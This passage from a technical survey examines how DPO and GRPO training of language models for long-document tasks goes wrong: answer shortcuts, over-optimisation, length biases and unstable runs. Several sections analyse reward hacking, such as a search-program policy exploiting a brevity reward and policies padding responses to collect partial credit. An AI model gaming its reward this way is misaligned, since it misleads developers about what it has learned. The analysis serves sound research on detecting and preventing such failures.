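The policy can answer some training questions by a shortcut, such as recalling the answer from pre-training, finding it in a single passage, or guessing it from the way the question was generated. This differs from reward hacking proper because the answer is correct and should be rewarded. But the policy hasn't practised the skill the question was meant to teach, and its test scores may also rise if the test has the same shortcut.

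GRPO can discourage careful reading when the model answers more accurately from memory than from the documents. Suppose half the rollouts for a question answer from memory and are right 90 percent of the time, while the other half answer from the documents and are right 40 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.65. Before rescaling, the rollouts that use memory have an average advantage of +0.25 and those that use the documents have one of −0.25, so the policy learns to consult the documents less.

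*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan et al., 2026) measures how common such shortcuts are in datasets whose questions combine facts from several passages. Three recent models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, answered each question with the full text, then again with the evidence for one step removed. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The last column gives the share of correct answers that a model no longer gave after the removal.

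| Dataset | Full text | Evidence for one step removed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

The models still correctly answered 83 percent of the HotpotQA questions they had gotten right with the full text, even after losing evidence they supposedly needed. Removing a similar amount of background text barely changed accuracy on the first three datasets, so the drops in accuracy come from the missing evidence.

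Much of the training data for long-document tasks comes from those three datasets. LoongRL took all its original questions from them, and Gao and Marttinen took 6,000 of their 9,000 examples. But Tao and colleagues audited finished models and didn't train any. Small policies may have memorized fewer facts than the audited models and may depend more on the text.

The problem also affects tests such as FRAMES, which many of the teams use. On 81 selected FRAMES questions, removing the evidence for one step prevented only 7 to 8 percent of correct answers. The questions are about subjects on Wikipedia, which large models know well. A higher FRAMES score can therefore come from better recall, better use of partial evidence, or better reading.

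### Removing the shortcuts

The most direct check for remembered answers is to ask a model each question without the documents and discard those it gets right, as *QwenLong-L1.5* did. Lv and colleagues instead required Gemini 2.5 Pro to confirm that the answer to each synthetic question followed from the document without outside knowledge. This shows that the document is sufficient, but not that the policy needs it. Some of the documents are books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright works. A question about a famous novel could pass the check even if the policy already knows the plot.

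Gao and Marttinen used MAVEN's verifier to filter out questions that one passage can answer. They discarded a question if any one passage had more than 80 percent of the value of all the needed passages together. For a full set with a value of 0.75, for example, they would discard the question if one passage alone exceeded 0.60.

The single-passage filter would keep the company question, although half the evidence is enough to answer it. Neither headline profit gives the answer alone, but the two together give 20 percent because the errors cancel. Changing the numbers would fix this. If the company had made 9 million from the warehouse instead of 6 million, underlying profit would have risen from 75 to 87 million, or 16 percent, while the headline figures would still give 20 percent. Gao and Marttinen don't report results without their filter, so its effect on training is unknown.

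Templates can also reveal the answer. In a generated multiple-choice question, the correct option may be the only one that fits the subject. Lv and colleagues told the model that wrote the questions to include plausible wrong options, and told Gemini to reject a question if a wrong option was too easy to spot. They also trained trial models on successive versions of the data. When progress on a task stalled, they inspected its examples for reward hacking, ambiguous answers and formatting shortcuts, and removed the flawed examples.

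This suggests that they found some such examples, but they don't say how many or separate the effect of removing them from that of adding new data. A stalled score is also an unreliable warning, because a shortcut that works on the benchmark too will raise the score, and nobody will look for the problem.

Xu and colleagues tried to block shortcuts when they wrote the data. The statement about Alice and salmon would stand out in an unrelated text, so they added similar statements about other foods. They replaced most of the names in their questions about web pages with letters, and also included pages about similar people and works.

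Lin and colleagues improved training with good distractors, but these don't remove every shortcut. The last two datasets in the table add misleading reasoning or plausible false trails, yet most correct answers stayed correct when a supporting passage was removed.

Tao and colleagues went further and rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They gave the people and things in each question fictional names, so a model can't rely on remembered answers. They then added a complete false path for each step. For example, if a question concerns a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, the text also describes one by his nephew and names the museum that displays each manuscript. The model therefore can't answer by looking for the only museum in the text.

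Removing the evidence for one step prevented 94.4 percent of correct answers to the rebuilt questions, compared with 27.4 percent for the original questions. With the full text, the models still answered 68.5 to 83.5 percent of the rebuilt questions correctly. When they were wrong, they gave the answer at the end of a false path about two thirds of the time. These results are the strongest evidence that a method of writing questions can remove shortcuts. No one has yet tested whether training on such questions improves how well models read.

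### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO's reward is implicit, so the policy has no separate reward to exploit during training, but the implicit reward can stop reflecting the quality of responses. Training widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. If that gap keeps growing while the policy's own answers get worse, DPO has over-optimised.

Likelihood displacement is one way this can happen. Suppose the reference model answers the question about underlying profit with "20 percent" in 30% of its attempts, "28 percent" in another 30%, and something else in the rest. After training on a pair that prefers "20 percent" to "28 percent", the policy might give those answers only 6% and 0.06% of the time. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.49, and the policy ranks the pair correctly. But it now gives some other answer 94% of the time, and the pair provides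 no information about whether those answers are good.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained with DPO and similar methods get worse when they move too far from the reference model, much as happens with older methods that use a separate reward model. The decline often began before the end of the first pass through the training data.

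Later experiments suggest that generating new pairs from the current policy is a partial remedy. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO did much better with such pairs than with fixed ones. If the policy starts giving a new kind of wrong answer, that answer can appear in the next pairs, and training can make it less likely. But the experiments didn't measure over-optimisation directly, and the method still depends on scoring the new answers correctly.

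The closest example for long documents comes from the LongPO experiments, where ordinary DPO lowered Mistral-7B's short-context scores. Over-optimisation may have contributed, but so may the reference model's weakness on long inputs. Separating the two causes would require the implicit reward and the test scores at several points in training. Stopping at the checkpoint with the best score on held-out questions is a sensible precaution either way.

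### Learning the style of the chosen answers

DPO increases whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, and in synthetic pairs that may be style. LongReward tests a variant in which a larger model writes the chosen answers and the model being trained writes the rejected ones. The model being trained can then lower the loss on every pair by imitating the larger model's style, whether or not it reads the document more carefully.

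A difference in style can also reduce how much the model learns about content. A new pair has a weight of 0.5 in the DPO update. If style alone creates a gap of 30 between the log-ratios, the margin at a β of 0.1 is 3 and the weight falls to 0.047. The pair then has about a tenth of its original influence on whether the model learns the correct figure.

Pairs from a single model can have this problem too. In LOGO, the rejected answers come partly from irrelevant text, so they may more often be vague or say that the information is missing. In SoLoPO, some rejected responses decline to answer. Every question in that dataset has an answer, so the policy could learn never to decline, even when a real document doesn't contain the answer.

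DetailDPO changes a single detail, and if that detail is a number, its lack of roundness may show that it was altered. For example, multiplying 90 million by 1.15 gives 103.5 million. If true figures are usually rounder than altered ones, the policy can learn to prefer round numbers without checking the document.

These are anticipated risks. The experiments described here didn't isolate the effect of style, and the trained models did improve on separate tests. A developer could check a dataset by training a small classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses without seeing the documents. If the classifier is nearly always right, the policy can learn the same distinction without reading the documents. Generating both responses with the same model and input, and using the correct one as the chosen response, should remove much of the difference in style.

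### A GRPO run that peaked early

*ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run whose test score collapsed. The model had to write short programs that search a product catalogue, so the task didn't involve long documents. Given a request for headphones from certain brands below a certain price, for example, the model combines exact filters with searches of text and images. The team trained Qwen3-4B on 20,000 synthetic requests and measured how often the first result was a correct product.

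Supervised fine-tuning reached 68.0 percent. GRPO raised this to 80.9 percent by step 300, but the score began to fall after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward, the score peaked at 80.8 percent and stayed stable.

The paper attributes the collapse to reward hacking, in which the model found degenerate programs that ran correctly and exploited loopholes in the reward. But it gives no examples of these programs and doesn't report whether the training reward kept rising as the test score fell. The results therefore show a collapse but don't fully establish reward hacking.

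The reward has a plausible loophole. A program earns one point for the right format, one for running, one if its first result is correct, and up to one for brevity, so a short program that runs but finds the wrong product can score three out of four. By the end of training, more than 99 percent of programs ran, so the first two points hardly distinguished them. If all four programs in a group find the wrong product, only brevity separates their scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a tiny difference in length produces advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers.

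The gain at the peak seems real. On 300 requests that people wrote independently, the GRPO model scored 78.3 percent, compared with 68.3 percent for the fine-tuned one. Stopping early therefore preserved most of the benefit, whatever caused the later collapse. A KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.001 didn't prevent the decline during GRPO.

It is less clear why DAPO held up. You et al. credit its clipping limits, which they say restrict how far an update can raise the probability of a rewarded token. But in their settings, DAPO allowed a larger increase than GRPO, 28 percent instead of 20. DAPO was stricter only about decreases, which it limited to 10 percent instead of 20.

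They also credit DAPO's selection of groups, which seems more likely to have helped. If DAPO discards groups in which every program finds the wrong product, the model is no longer updated based on how short those programs are. The team didn't test the two changes separately or repeat the runs with other random seeds. On a second task, searching emails, neither method became unstable in 843 steps, so the evidence that DAPO is more stable comes from a single comparison.

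## How do DPO and GRPO distort the length of answers?

A reward can directly favour short or long answers, as the points for brevity did in the product-search run. But training can also change the length of answers when the reward doesn't depend on length, because the DPO and GRPO formulas treat long and short responses differently. Length here means the length of the response alone. The 60,000 tokens of company reports influence the answer, but neither loss includes terms for them.

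### The sum over tokens in DPO

In DPO, the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Suppose the policy makes every token about 1 percent more probable than the reference model does, which is a log-ratio of 0.01. A 100-token response then has a log-ratio of 1, and a 300-token response has a log-ratio of 3. With β at 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.1 and 0.3, although the change per token is the same.

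DPO's margin sums log-probabilities over tokens, so the longer response in a pair has more influence on it. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, raising the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.01 widens the margin by 0.3. Lowering every token in the rejected response by the same amount widens it by only 0.1. Most of the available gain therefore comes from making the long response more likely, including the probability of continuing at the point where the short one stopped. If the long response is the rejected one, most of the gain comes from making it less likely.

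Longer chosen answers in the data are a separate cause. People and judge models often prefer the longer of two answers, and synthetic pairs can also differ in length. In SoLoPO, for example, a rejected response may be just "No answer". DetailDPO largely avoids the problem because its two answers differ in a single detail, which leaves little difference in length for the sum to magnify.

### Answers twice as long as the data

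DPO can make a model's answers much longer even when the chosen answers in its training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found this with two sets of human preferences. The chosen answers averaged 5 percent longer than the rejected ones in conversations with an assistant (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and 8 percent longer in summaries of Reddit posts (37.9 against 35.2). After DPO, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The answers were longest with small values of β, which let the policy move further from the reference model.

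Park and colleagues then found that length explained little of the variance in the implicit reward for responses in the dataset, but 30 to 46 percent of it for the policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as older methods exploit a separate reward model.

Part of that correlation would probably appear even if training hadn't favoured length. When the policy generates the text, the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer answers tend to have a higher total. The doubling in length is therefore better evidence of a problem than the correlation is.

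The judge's length bias can hide the problem. GPT-4, which tends to prefer longer text, compared the models' answers with the chosen answers in the data. On the conversations, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, though the answers kept getting longer with further training. A developer who looked only at the early win rate would have seen rapid improvement.

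### Corrections for DPO

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward and repeat the derivation of DPO. The loss becomes

L = −log σ( margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

where the margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards. With α at 0.01, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100, the extra term is 2. The pair's weight at the start of training is then 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is the shorter one, the weight is 0.88. The lengths are constants, so the term changes how much each pair counts but not the direction of its update. It makes the policy learn mostly from pairs in which the better answer is also shorter.

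At the same β, the length term made answers much shorter and had no significant effect on the win rate. Standard DPO can also produce shorter answers if β is large, but then the policy learns less from the preferences. When Park and colleagues compared models with similar answer lengths, the win rate with the length term was close to 20 percent higher on conversations and 15 percent higher on summaries. In the run they tracked over two passes through the data, the model with the length term kept improving and finished ahead of standard DPO, with answers little more than half as long.

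The LD-DPO method in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) changes the response probabilities instead. It keeps the log-probabilities of tokens up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies those of later tokens by a number between 0 and 1. For example, if one response has 300 tokens and the other has 100, both with a log-ratio of 0.01 per token, multiplying by 0.5 reduces the longer response's total from 3 to 2. Multiplying by 0 reduces it to 1, the same as the shorter response's total.

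Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The answers were 10 to 40 percent shorter than with DPO, and the models scored higher on general tests of conversation. The number that sets how much later tokens are discounted needs tuning. Liu and colleagues tried ten values, which may have given their method some advantage over the alternatives.

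Their theoretical explanation for DPO's length bias is less convincing. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each whole response and find that the derivative is much larger for the less probable response, which is usually the longer one. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the derivative for a chosen response of 300 tokens would be about 10⁶⁰ times as large as for a rejected response of 100 tokens. But training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, where this factor cancels and both responses have exactly the same weight. The longer response has more influence because it has more tokens, so the correction can still work even though the explanation is wrong.

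LD-DPO is risky for questions about documents, because the later tokens it discounts may contain the evidence. Suppose a rejected answer gives a figure of 28 percent in 200 tokens, while the chosen one takes 300 because it also deducts the profit on the warehouse. LD-DPO would discount the last 100 tokens of the chosen answer, which may include the deduction. A developer could reduce this risk by choosing pairs of similar length.

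SimPO also corrects for length, because its reward is an average over tokens and so doesn't grow with the length of the response. LOGO uses SimPO, so it includes this correction. LongReward doesn't, and its answers became longer. Its completeness score may have contributed, since an answer that includes more of the relevant material scores higher.

### Dividing by response length in GRPO

The original GRPO formula also averages over the tokens of each response, and this creates a different bias. In a group of eight with two correct rollouts, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The formula divides these by the number of tokens in the rollout, so each token gets the following share:

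| Rollout | Share per token at 100 tokens | Share per token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Training encourages the token that ends a correct answer and discourages the token that ends a wrong one, in both cases ten times as strongly after 100 tokens as after 1,000. Correct answers therefore push the policy towards shorter responses, and wrong answers push it towards longer ones.

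Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, say that responses should therefore grow when accuracy is low and shrink when it is high. This doesn't follow directly, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. With one correct rollout and seven wrong ones, the correct one's advantage is as large as the other seven combined, with the opposite sign. Liu and colleagues consider the net effect in GRPO fairly small, because the pushes toward longer and shorter responses roughly balance.

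Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, provide some indirect evidence by separating the effects of wrong and correct answers. They trained reasoning models on maths problems using GRPO with division by length, updating some only on wrong answers and others only on correct ones. They then tested each model with output limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.9 points lower under the smaller limit after training on wrong answers, and 1.3 points lower after training on correct ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the drops were 5.3 and 3.8 points. One would expect this pattern if training on wrong answers made responses longer. However, the drop in score measures length only indirectly, and Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to correct answers helping the model fit its training conditions.

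Dr. GRPO and DAPO are two common fixes. Dr. GRPO does not divide by response length, so a token gets the same weight in a short response as in a long one. DAPO adds up the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. If the eight rollouts have 4,000 tokens in total, each token of a wrong answer gets −0.58/4,000, or −0.000145, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. Widely used training packages have adopted this single average. If the program averages separately for each question, questions with long answers still get less weight per token than questions with short ones, but correct and wrong answers to the same question no longer push the length in opposite directions.

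### A stronger bias in GSPO

GSPO, which Thomson Reuters chose for its long-context model, uses a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Its gradient is again divided by response length. Liu and colleagues argue that clipping makes this bias worse. When a response crosses the clipping limit, GSPO drops all of its tokens from the update. Developers usually set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, so GSPO drops wrong answers more often than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the updates, which pushes the model toward short responses.

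Liu and colleagues' method, LUSPO, cancels the division by length by multiplying each response's loss by its number of tokens. This tests the effect of that division more cleanly than comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which also drops the division by the standard deviation. The table gives the average score on competition maths (four tests for the first model and two for the second) and the average response length on held-out problems.

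| Model | Score, GSPO | Score, LUSPO | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 37.3 | 41.3 | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 68.0 | 80.0 | 6,757 | 11,014 |

The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.2 to 76.3. That test has only 30 problems, but the model also gained 6.9 points on AIME 2024.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images. Under the same conditions, its responses became longer with GRPO and far shorter with GSPO. Average scores were similar, 44.0 for GRPO and 43.6 for GSPO, so shorter responses did little harm on these questions. LUSPO scored 45.6. When the team added harder maths problems to the training data, responses grew even with GSPO, which suggests that although the loss can favour short answers, a task that needs more reasoning can outweigh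 this effect.

### Does GRPO lengthen only when correct answers are longer?

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this account. They derive that GRPO lengthens responses only if the correct rollouts are longer than the wrong ones, so the policy can't exploit length. To measure the push, they add up the advantages of all tokens that continue a response and subtract the advantage of each token that ends one. For a group of N rollouts whose rewards have standard deviation s, the result is

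push = N × s × (average length of correct rollouts − average length of wrong rollouts)

A positive number means longer responses. If two of eight rollouts are correct, and the correct ones average 500 tokens while the wrong ones average 300, the push is 8 × 0.433 × 200, or about 690. If the correct ones average 300 tokens and the wrong ones 500, it is about −690.

The derivation gives every token the full advantage, as in DAPO's version of the loss, which Han and colleagues use. Dividing by response length changes the result. Take a group of four, with two correct rollouts of 500 tokens each and two wrong ones of 100 and 1,000 tokens. The advantages are +1 and −1, and the correct rollouts are shorter on average, at 500 tokens against 550. With equal weight for every token, the push is

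500 + 500 − 100 − 1,000 = −100

so training shortens the responses. With the original division, the total weight of each response is just its advantage. These totals cancel across the group, and only the tokens that end the responses are left to decide the result:

−2 × (1/500 + 1/500 − 1/100 − 1/1,000) = +0.014

Training now pushes towards longer responses, although the correct ones are shorter. (Only the signs are comparable, because the first figure hasn't been divided by the number of tokens.) The disagreement therefore comes mostly from the choice of loss. The claim in *Cliff* holds for DAPO's average but not for the original GRPO formula.

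The measure is rough even for DAPO's average, because it counts every token that continues a response, including those in the middle of a sentence, where the policy would almost never have stopped. Han and colleagues also didn't test the prediction. Responses grew during their GRPO run, which according to the formula means that correct rollouts were longer than incorrect ones, but they don't report the two lengths separately. Mu and colleagues cite an earlier observation that most responses that run past the length limit are wrong. This gives some reason to check whether correct rollouts were longer, though it doesn't contradict the formula, which compares answers to the same question and leaves out responses cut off at the limit.

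The reward that Han and colleagues propose creates an incentive to write more. A stronger model finds the first mistake in each wrong rollout, and the tokens before the mistake get a higher advantage than those after it. In the company reports example, a rollout that handled the 2021 correction properly and then missed the warehouse would get some credit for the first part. A parameter sets how much credit the tokens before the mistake get. At its highest value, they get as much as the tokens in a correct answer, so the policy can gain by lengthening the steps it is unlikely to get wrong, for instance by restating the 2021 figures several times.

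Experiments with Qwen3-4B on maths suggest that this happened. Plain GRPO had an average score of 61.7 and an average response length of 1,279 tokens. With the credit at zero, which still spares these tokens the penalty for the mistake, the score was 65.7 and the length was 1,506 tokens. At the highest credit, the score fell to 64.0 while the length rose to 1,959 tokens. Han and colleagues therefore set the credit to zero and treat any response that reaches the length limit as wrong from the first token.

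### Collapse to very short answers

Developers who want shorter responses often add a length penalty to the reward. The milder kind applies only when a response nears the maximum length. QwenLong-L1's recipe for long documents and the LUSPO experiments both use this kind. In the LUSPO experiments, the text-only models had a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the penalty started 4,096 tokens before the limit and rose to 0.3.

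GRPO can turn a small penalty into a large update. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, and one of them gets a penalty of 0.15 for its length of 30,720 tokens. That rollout's advantage is −2.65, and the others get +0.38 each. A group with seven correct answers and one wrong one would have the same advantages. As in the product-search run, length alone determines the advantages when accuracy doesn't differ within a group.

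Groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong are common. Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular maths datasets and found a mixture of correct and wrong answers for only 46.9 percent of the problems in one and 27.1 percent in the other. The remaining problems provide no training signal in plain GRPO, but with a penalty on every token, they would train the model to write less.

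Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested this over a long run by training Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 1,200 steps with groups of 16. Correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. In some runs, the reward for wrong answers also depended on their length, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Before training, the model solved 88.8 percent of MATH-500 and used 5,553 tokens on average. The table gives the percentage solved and the average number of tokens.

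| Length term for wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first run | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 84.4% / 2,255 |
| None, second run | 87.8% / 2,778 | 67.8% / 970 | 59.6% / 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 65.8% / 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 62.8% / 832 | 61.8% / 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% / 3,874 | 82.8% / 1,812 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

At step 400, every run looked successful, with shorter responses and almost the same accuracy. All the runs with a length term for wrong answers then collapsed, and the smallest weight was no safer than the largest. Across the wider set of rewards that Lee and colleagues tried, all eight with a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsed. One of the other six collapsed; these six limited the term to correct answers, had no length term, or used a simple threshold.

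The division by the standard deviation explains why a small weight didn't help. In a group where every answer is wrong, multiplying the length term by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to claim that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more alike.

The explanation also depends on longer wrong answers losing more reward, but the formula printed in the main text penalizes the shortest wrong answers most. If the experiments used that formula, the penalty encouraged longer wrong answers, and something else must have caused the collapse. A simpler reward in the same study avoids this ambiguity by subtracting up to 0.3 from every answer, correct or wrong, in proportion to its length. It also led to collapse, with 68.0 percent solved and 561 tokens at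 step 1,200.

Limiting the bonus to correct answers removes the pressure from groups where every answer is wrong, but not from groups where every answer is correct. Suppose half the answers in such a group have 2,000 tokens and half have 2,100. Their rewards differ by less than 0.004, but their advantages are +1 and −1. The model already solved most problems of this kind before training, so such groups were probably common. That may be why the second run without a length term for wrong answers also collapsed.

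Lee and colleagues propose a reward called ACOER to prevent this. It gives the bonus only to correct answers, measures their length against a recent average, and lowers the weight of the bonus when accuracy falls. At step 1,200, the model solved 88.4 percent of MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a reduction of 62 percent. But changing the weight has no effect in a group where every answer is correct, for the same reason as before, so it isn't clear why ACOER would be safe there. One of the two runs with the simpler bonus also stayed stable, so showing that ACOER is more reliable would take several runs.

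Stopping training early is an easier defence. Training with one of the rewards that later collapsed had shortened responses by 55 percent at step 400, when the model still solved 87.6 percent of the problems. Mu and colleagues limited their length reward to correct answers on easier problems. Among the checkpoints whose validation score had fallen by no more than a point, they chose the one with the shortest responses. Combined with an 8,192-token limit during training, this shortened responses by 26 percent, compared with 6 percent for the limit alone.

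### When longer reasoning is useful

A longer response isn't exploitation if the extra tokens make it correct more often. With the company reports, a policy that checks for notes about the 2023 profit will write more than one that accepts the headline figure, and it will more often reach the correct answer of 20 percent. A policy that repeats the headline figures three times also writes more, but it will still give the wrong answer of 28 percent. A developer can't tell these two policies apart by average length alone, and has to compare length with accuracy.

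Longer responses came with higher scores in some maths experiments and lower scores in others. LUSPO's responses were about 50 to 60 percent longer than GSPO's and its scores were clearly higher, which suggests that GSPO had cut useful reasoning. In *Cliff*, giving the highest credit for correct steps led to longer responses and lower scores. The right length also depends on the problem. On the easiest level of MATH-500, ACOER reduced the average response from 2,814 tokens to 603, and the model still solved 97.7 percent of the problems. On the hardest level, it reduced the average from 8,404 tokens to 3,986, and accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent.

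The output limit in a test can make this comparison misleading. Mu and colleagues trained two reasoning models with a limit of 8,192 tokens and tested them on AIME 2024 with two limits. The table shows how accuracy changed.

| Model | Output limit in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8,192 | 19.2 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 32,768 | 28.8 | 36.4 |
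| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,192 | 39.3 | 51.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32,768 | 55.3 | 54.4 |

The larger model seems to have gained 12 points with the lower limit, but it gained nothing with the higher one. It had learned to finish within the lower limit, which is useful if users face the same limit, but it hadn't become better at solving these problems. The smaller model improved with both limits, though by less with the higher one.

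Experiments on long documents rarely separate these effects. In *QwenLong-L1.5*, response length and average score both rose during training with plain GRPO. The extra length may have been useful, since answers that combine many passages take more tokens, but the two rising together doesn't show that one caused the other. Xu and colleagues found a gain on DocFinQA with every dataset, and some of that gain may also come from answers finishing within the output limit. Retesting the trained and untrained models with a higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

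## Why does training become unstable, and what steadies it?

A run becomes unstable when updates that used to help start to make the policy worse, often within a few dozen steps. The reward may rise for a hundred steps and then drop to zero. Or the policy may concentrate its probability on so few answers that its rollouts are nearly identical, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare. Since the reward can keep rising until shortly before a failure, developers also watch the probability of correct answers, the size of the gradient and the entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, 0.69 if two tokens share it equally and 2.3 if ten do.

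### How DPO can make both answers less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

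An update meant to favour an answer can make it less likely, because a model doesn't store a separate probability for each answer. Suppose a model replies with one word, and a single internal number h affects its score for every word. Raising h by 1 adds 2 to the score for "Yes", subtracts 1 from the score for "No" and subtracts 2 from the score for "Never". A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The only way to widen the gap between their scores is to raise h, which lowers the score for "Never" more than the score for "No".

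| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 85% | 45% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 10% | 2% |
| Yes | +2 | 5% | 53% |

"No" has gone from 8.5 to 23 times as likely as "Never". With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.64, even though the model's most likely reply is now "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes"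 to "No" also cut the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was benign because other spellings of "yes" became more likely instead. These figures are averages over ten prompts, taken at the largest drop during training.

Their theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the two answers similarly. They measure this similarity with the CHES score:

CHES = A·B − A·A

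A is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the chosen response, and B is the same sum for the rejected response. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. In one experiment, DPO was meant to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but it lowered the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than the common remedy of adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

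These experiments used short prompts. Long-document pairs may tend to have high scores, because two answers about the same company reports, for example, will quote many of the same figures. DetailDPO's pairs are an extreme case because they differ in a single detail. A and B are then almost equal, so the score is close to zero. That is high, since dissimilar answers of similar length usually score well below zero. DetailDPO still cut the share of wrong details by more than half, so any displacement can't have done much harm.

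### The same problem in GRPO

GRPO raises the probability of correct rollouts and lowers the probability of wrong ones. If the two are similar, lowering the probability of the wrong ones can also pull down the correct ones, so the probability of correct responses stagnates or falls. Researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement. In December 2025, Deng, Li and colleagues identified it in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* as the cause of a collapse that several teams had seen when training search agents.

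These agents write a search query, read three retrieved Wikipedia passages, and then either search again or answer. The reward depends only on the final answer. Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps with all four Qwen2.5 models the team tried. In the run they describe in detail, the probability of correct responses hardly changed at first while the reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120, the probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability fell sharply, the gradient exploded, and the reward fell too.

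Deng and colleagues call the acceleration a "death spiral". When training penalises a token with probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. The gradient is therefore nine times as large for a token with probability 0.1 as for one with probability 0.9. As the policy assigns lower probabilities to the tokens it generates, its wrong rollouts contain more unlikely tokens, so the penalties produce larger gradients and lower the probabilities further. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, while response length and the share of valid searches stayed almost constant.

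To test the effect of single updates, the team took 50 training questions and dropped those whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong. They then applied one GRPO update for each remaining question, starting from the same checkpoint each time. With checkpoints from steps 120 to 140, the update made correct rollouts less likely for more than half the questions.

Training becomes unstable partly because wrong rollouts often begin well. By step 140, the first search in about 60 percent of wrong rollouts retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct one. GRPO still penalised those searches, because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The retrieved text adds to the instability. The model didn't write that text, and it gave lower probabilities to its own next words after more rounds of searching.

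Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when a query or answer in a rollout becomes less likely than it was under the policy that generated it. The penalty applies only to rollouts with an advantage of zero or more, and only to the tokens whose probability fell. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the collapse was delayed from about step 200 to step 220, and with a weight of 0.2, training stayed stable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.3 on seven sets of questions when trained with LLDS, compared with 39.6 when trained with plain GRPO. The GRPO score comes from an earlier project's best checkpoint before training collapsed, so other differences between the two projects may account for some of the gap.

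The success of LLDS supports the team's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a penalty that limits how far the policy can move might also prevent a collapse with a different cause. As written, LLDS has no effect if the developer makes only one update per batch, because the policy being updated is still the one that generated the rollouts.

### Why long documents may make it worse

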